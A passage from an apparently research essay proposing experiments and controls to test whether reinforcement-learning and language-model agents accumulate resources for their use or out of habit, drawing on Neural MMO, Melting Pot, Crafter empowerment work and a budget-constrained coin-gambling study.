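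As a side effect, agents will find it much harder to learn, which is partly why the leading 2023 entrants added rewards for gold or trade. Rewarding survival alone is unlikely to be enough either. Suárez and colleagues report that even the best policies in the previous competition did not learn to use all the game's systems. They think this is probably because the broad survival goal favours a few dominant strategies.

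The next change is to raise the limits on how much an agent can hold. The maximum amounts of food and water are settings in the 2021 version, but changing them can affect other rules. In version 2.0, a foliage tile refills an agent's food to its maximum of 100. If the maximum were 1,000 and a tile still refilled it completely, one visit would feed an agent for 200 ticks. Agents also recover health only while food and water are above half. If that means half the maximum, an agent would need 500 of each to heal, giving it a new reason to hold more. A designer should set the amount of food per tile and the level needed for healing separately from the maximum.

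Lifting the 12-item limit would make sales easier to interpret, because agents would no longer have to sell things just to make room. But unlimited storage would make a large stock less informative, because an agent would lose nothing by keeping every item it finds. A small penalty for each item carried, such as slower movement, would discourage agents from keeping junk.

Agents should also learn their task late, after they have had time to prepare. This is difficult when they die quickly. Trained fighters in the 2021 experiments lived for 52 ticks on average. If their risk of dying were constant, about 38 per cent would reach tick 50 and fewer than one in 10,000 would reach tick 500. Drawing the task earlier or making the world safer would give more agents a chance to use what they had saved. The possible tasks must also require different things, since an agent that will need a weapon for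 any task can simply get one.

The last change is to let an agent's wealth survive its death, for example by passing its gold to the next agent that enters for the same team. This has no effect on training if an agent's total reward still ends when it dies, because that total then excludes the heir's reward. The designer has to treat the heir's life as a continuation of the dead agent's, or give both agents a shared team reward. Agents then lose less by dying, so they may take more risks, and the designer may need to keep a penalty for dying. Later agents may also inherit so much that they have no reason to earn anything.

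To see whether these changes work, researchers would need to record gold and items at every tick. The logging function in the 2021 version saves data when an agent dies. An agent that starved has no food left by then, so the data doesn't show how much it once stored.

### Melting Pot: a store that others can raid

In Commons Harvest, a player eats an apple by walking onto it, so it cannot save the apple. The simplest change is to have players pick apples up first and eat them with a separate action. This change alone would not lead to saving. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple eaten 50 steps later is worth about 0.61 points, so the player should eat it immediately.

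Players also need a reason to wait. Suppose an apple gives 1 point only if the player has not eaten for ten steps, and no apples grow during a winter of 100 steps. A player who eats one apple every ten steps then needs ten stored apples to last the winter. At the start of winter, those ten apples are worth about 6.0 points in a safe store, and an eleventh is worth nothing.

The store's value changes if others can raid it. With a 1 per cent chance per step that a raider takes everything, the ten apples are worth about 3.9 points. An eleventh apple still adds nothing, because the raider would take it too. But if a raider can take only one apple at a time, the eleventh is a useful spare. The designer therefore determines whether extra apples have option value by choosing how much a raider can take.

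Private stores would also change the problem that Commons Harvest was built to study. Apples help others regrow only while they are on the trees. Players preparing for winter might therefore strip the orchard even faster, so a researcher should record the apples left on the trees as well as those in store. If raids are allowed, an agent may also store little because it expects to be robbed. Running the same game with safe stores would show how much raids reduce what agents store.

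The rule change would also make the existing bots unusable, because they were trained under the old rules and have not learned to eat what they pick up. Researchers would have to train new bots before they could test agents with unfamiliar partners.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes a world with a similar delay between getting food and using it. A salty bean brings an immediate benefit but reduces the agent's hydration later, and a hydration bean makes up for the loss. An agent can therefore get a hydration bean first, keep it while eating the salty one, and use it when its hydration drops. The agent is saving for later, but it saves only one bean. Because the loss always comes, the agent knows what it will need, so the bean has no option value.

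### When running out ends the run

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that ending an agent's run when it has nothing left can encourage gambling, even if the rule is meant to encourage saving. In the paper's model, each reward or loss changes the agent's budget, and the run stops if the budget reaches zero. A loss can't take more than the agent has, so a loss of 100 takes only 10 from an agent with a budget of 10.

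Under this rule, the best action for an agent that maximises its total reward depends on its budget and the time left. With a large budget, it should choose the action with the highest average reward. With a small budget and a long future, it tends to do better by playing safe, because it would lose all future rewards if it ran out. With a small budget and little time left, it may do better to gamble, since it keeps any winnings and can lose very little.

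One of their examples uses two coins. Flipping the silver coin always pays 1 dollar. Flipping the golden coin wins or loses 10 dollars with equal probability, so its average payoff is zero. An agent that starts with 1 dollar and has three rounds should still choose gold first. With the best choices afterwards, it finishes with an average of 6.875 dollars if it starts with gold and 6.50 if it starts with silver. With ten rounds, it should start with silver, because ten silver flips leave it with 11 dollars for certain, while one golden flip followed by nine silver ones leaves it with an average of 10.

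This has a strange effect on the value of one more unit. With one round left and less than 8 dollars, the agent should choose gold. If it has b dollars, its expected gain is

½ × 10 − ½ × b = 5 − b/2.

Each extra dollar therefore lowers the expected gain by 50 cents, because the agent has more to lose. The agent is still better off with the dollar, since it counts towards the agent's total. But the marginal measure of instrumental value leaves out that direct payment, so one more dollar has negative value by that measure.

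The budget in this model is also the agent's accumulated reward, so the study doesn't show that agents will stockpile something they aren't rewarded for. It is more useful as a warning to designers about penalties. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that a larger penalty for the bad outcome doesn't deter an agent that can't lose more than it has. A starving agent in Neural MMO, for example, might attack a much stronger opponent because it is about to die anyway. To discourage such risks, the designer has to make a safer alternative more rewarding or give the agent a longer future to protect.

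### Rewarding agents for keeping their options open

The agents in *Scaling Empowered Agents* did gather materials first and use them later, which is much closer to what a study of accumulation needs. The researchers trained two policies for the survival game Crafter. One learned a range of skills, each identified by a list of 16 numbers, and the other learned to reach states where those skills led to clearly different futures. The researchers measured this difference by how easily a classifier could identify the skill in use from what happened next.

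The quantity behind this reward is

I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s),

where Z is the skill, S₊ is a later state and s is the state in which the skill starts. It measures, in bits, how much the later state reveals about which skill the agent chose. The empowerment of a state is the highest value the agent could achieve from there, and the researchers' method estimates a lower bound on it.

In each episode, the second policy controlled the agent for 100 steps, then one of the skills controlled it for up to 900 more. The agent collected materials such as wood and saplings in the first phase and used them to craft tools and build in the second. Agents reached an average of seven or eight of Crafter's 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without outside rewards. These averages come from five training runs, each tested in 128 random worlds. The main illustrations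 of gathering and building come from one training run each, but the appendix shows examples of building from the other four.

The main limitation is that the researchers rewarded option value directly. They also measured empowerment only over 12 features of the agent's inventory, leaving out health, hunger and thirst. They therefore rewarded the agent for being able to change its inventory in many ways, and collecting materials is an obvious way to gain that ability.

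The reward could also make useless things attractive, since the ability to pick up and drop pebbles of a hundred colours would presumably count as empowerment. The researchers recognise that an agent can gain empowerment over things that don't matter, and they restrict the features they count partly for this reason.

Achievements are also an imperfect measure of empowerment. The variation of the method that reached the most achievements, more than nine, used a reward that no longer estimated empowerment. Some of the gathering may therefore have come from a general push to explore. The discount factor was also 0.95, so what an agent could do 100 steps later counted less than 1 per cent as much as what it could do immediately. This gave agents little reason to build up stocks for the distant future.

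The paper also describes an agent with an ordinary goal. It was rewarded only for each step it stayed alive, and it learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. This is some evidence against the idea that almost any goal leads agents to gather resources. But surviving in Crafter may not require much equipment, and the researchers do not report how much this agent collected. A better test would use several goals that need different tools and pick one at random after the agent has had time to prepare. Its gathering could then be compared with that of the empowered agent, whose goal is to have options.

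### Separating use from habit

Even when a rule change makes accumulation worthwhile, an agent may accumulate for some other reason. The four-goods example gives precise predictions for telling these reasons apart. The table compares an agent that earns coins only when they are useful with one that has learned to always earn them, assuming a work penalty of 0.1 per step.

| Test | Earns coins for their use | Earns coins out of habit |
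|---|---|---|
| Good unknown, ten steps | 10 coins | 10 coins |
| Good known in advance | No coins, ten units of the good | 10 coins |
| Shop permanently closed | No coins, ten units gathered blind | 10 coins |
| Starts with 16 coins | 4 more | 10 more |
| Starts with 20 coins | None | 10 more |
| Thirty steps before the draw | 20 coins, then stops | 30 coins |

The agents do the same thing in the first row, so a researcher who sees an agent with a large stock in the ordinary game can't tell which kind of agent it is.

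### Worlds where the stock is useless

Closing the shop removes the only use for coins without changing how the agent gets them. Neural MMO could similarly let agents earn gold but give them nothing to buy with it, and Melting Pot could let players store apples that they can never eat. Gathering should take the same effort as before, so that agents don't stop just because it has become harder.

There are two ways to run this control, and they answer different questions. One is to train new agents in a world where the shop is closed. If they still learn to earn coins, they are probably rewarded for coins in some way or get them as a by-product of something else they do. If they learn not to earn coins, agents in the ordinary game probably earned them to spend at the shop.

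The other way is to train an agent with an open shop, then close the shop during testing. If the agent stops earning coins, it has probably learned to connect them with the shop. If it keeps earning them, it may be acting out of habit, like the agent in Thorstad's example that kept collecting keys, or it may not realise that the shop is closed. Training should therefore include both open and closed shops, with a clear sign showing whether each shop is open.

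*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a control of this kind. In one small grid world, a language-model agent had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to its goal, and always succeeded. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The paper reports that such useless objects still influenced the agent systematically. Fetching the key in the first world is therefore weak evidence that the agent wanted it only for the door. Filling an inventory with wood could likewise be weak evidence that an agent wants the wood only for its uses.

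### Starting rich

Giving agents a large stock of resources at the start tests whether they gather because they need more. If an agent earns fewer coins when it starts with more, it is responding to the falling value of each extra coin. It probably isn't responding to that value if it earns another ten coins however many it already has.

Giving an agent extra coin at the start is easy in Gather-Trade-Build, where starting coin is a setting, normally zero. Under the original rules, though, the test would be misleading, because extra coin adds less utility when an agent is already rich. The agent may stop working because coin has become less rewarding rather than because it has enough to spend. The test makes sense only after coin is removed from the utility formula.

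Agents should start with different amounts during training too. An agent that has always begun with nothing may behave oddly when it is given 20 coins, just because the situation is new.

A related test measures the value of a stock to the agent more directly. The Crafter researchers copied states in the simulator and ran several skills from the same starting point. One could copy a state in the same way, add two coins to one copy and let the agent continue in both. The average difference in reward over many repetitions, excluding any reward given directly for the coins, is their value under the agent's policy. In the four-goods example, the difference should be 3 for an agent that has fewer than 19 coins, will earn ten at most and can't reach 20 in time without the added coins. If it is near zero in that case, the agent probably hasn't learned to spend the coins.

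### Near the end of the episode

The end-of-episode check for wood in Gather-Trade-Build also works for coins. In the example, coins become useless once the agent has bought its ten units or the shop has closed for good, so an agent that gathers coins to spend them should then stop. Besides giving agents a clock, researchers should vary the episode length to check that agents respond to the clock and haven't just learned to stop at a particular step.

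If an agent spends its stock shortly before the end, that is also useful evidence that it has learned how to turn the stock into reward. But the work on limited budgets suggests that an agent with little left may take wild risks near the end, so its stock may disappear because it gambled and lost. Researchers should look at what the agent did with its stock as well as how quickly the stock fell.

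### A small version with a known answer

An agent that doesn't accumulate resources may be right not to, or it may have failed to learn to. Researchers can find out which by making a version of the world small enough for a computer to work out the best policy exactly, then checking whether that policy accumulates. Dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step. Jarne Ornia and colleagues used it for their coin game and for a larger problem with ten actions and 41 possible outcomes.

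The four-goods example is also small enough to solve exactly. In ten steps, an agent that starts with nothing can end up with only 3,003 different combinations of coins and goods. A computer can find the best action for each combination at each step, and the researcher can compare these actions with the trained agent's. If the agent earns no coins when the best policy earns ten, it has failed to learn something useful. But if the best policy also earns none, the rules give the agent no reason to save, and more training won't help.

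With several agents, the best policy depends on what the others do. A researcher can hold the other agents' behaviour fixed and calculate the best response, but the result applies only to those agents. The full platforms are far too large to solve this way. An agent that saves correctly in the small world may still fail in Neural MMO, but the researcher would know that the training method can produce saving.

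### Changing the prompt

Language-model agents need a further control because they may respond to how a researcher describes the world. A researcher can describe the four-goods example in a short prompt and then change either the facts or the wording. Changes to the facts include revealing the good in advance, closing the shop or starting the agent with 20 coins. To change the wording, the researcher can call the coins "blue tokens", describe the task as a game or add a story about a hard winter.

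If the agent's stock changes only with the facts, the agent is probably working out what coins are useful for. If its stock changes only with the wording, the agent is more likely playing a role that the prompt suggests. If both matter, comparing the sizes of the two effects shows how much a result depends on one particular prompt.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues ran a similar experiment on five language models, using the silver and golden coins. With ten rounds, all five chose silver, the correct answer. With three rounds, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when told to spend as much time as they needed, and the other two chose silver. When told to answer quickly and intuitively, the reasoning models switched to silver.

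The researchers suggest that the models must reason enough to discover that their losses are limited. This is plausible, although an instruction to answer "intuitively" may also make a model more likely to give a conventionally cautious answer. The researchers describe the results as qualitative and do not claim statistical significance.

Their printed answers also show that a model can make the right choice for the wrong reason. In the game with ten rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose silver, but only after wrongly calculating that an agent with 1 dollar could lose the full 10, and it concluded that silver is always best. The same calculation would have led it to choose silver with three rounds, where it had correctly limited the loss and chosen gold. A language model that saves exactly 20 coins could also be right by accident, so researchers should change the price and check that the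 number saved changes with it. At 3 coins a unit, for example, an agent with plenty of time to prepare should save 30.
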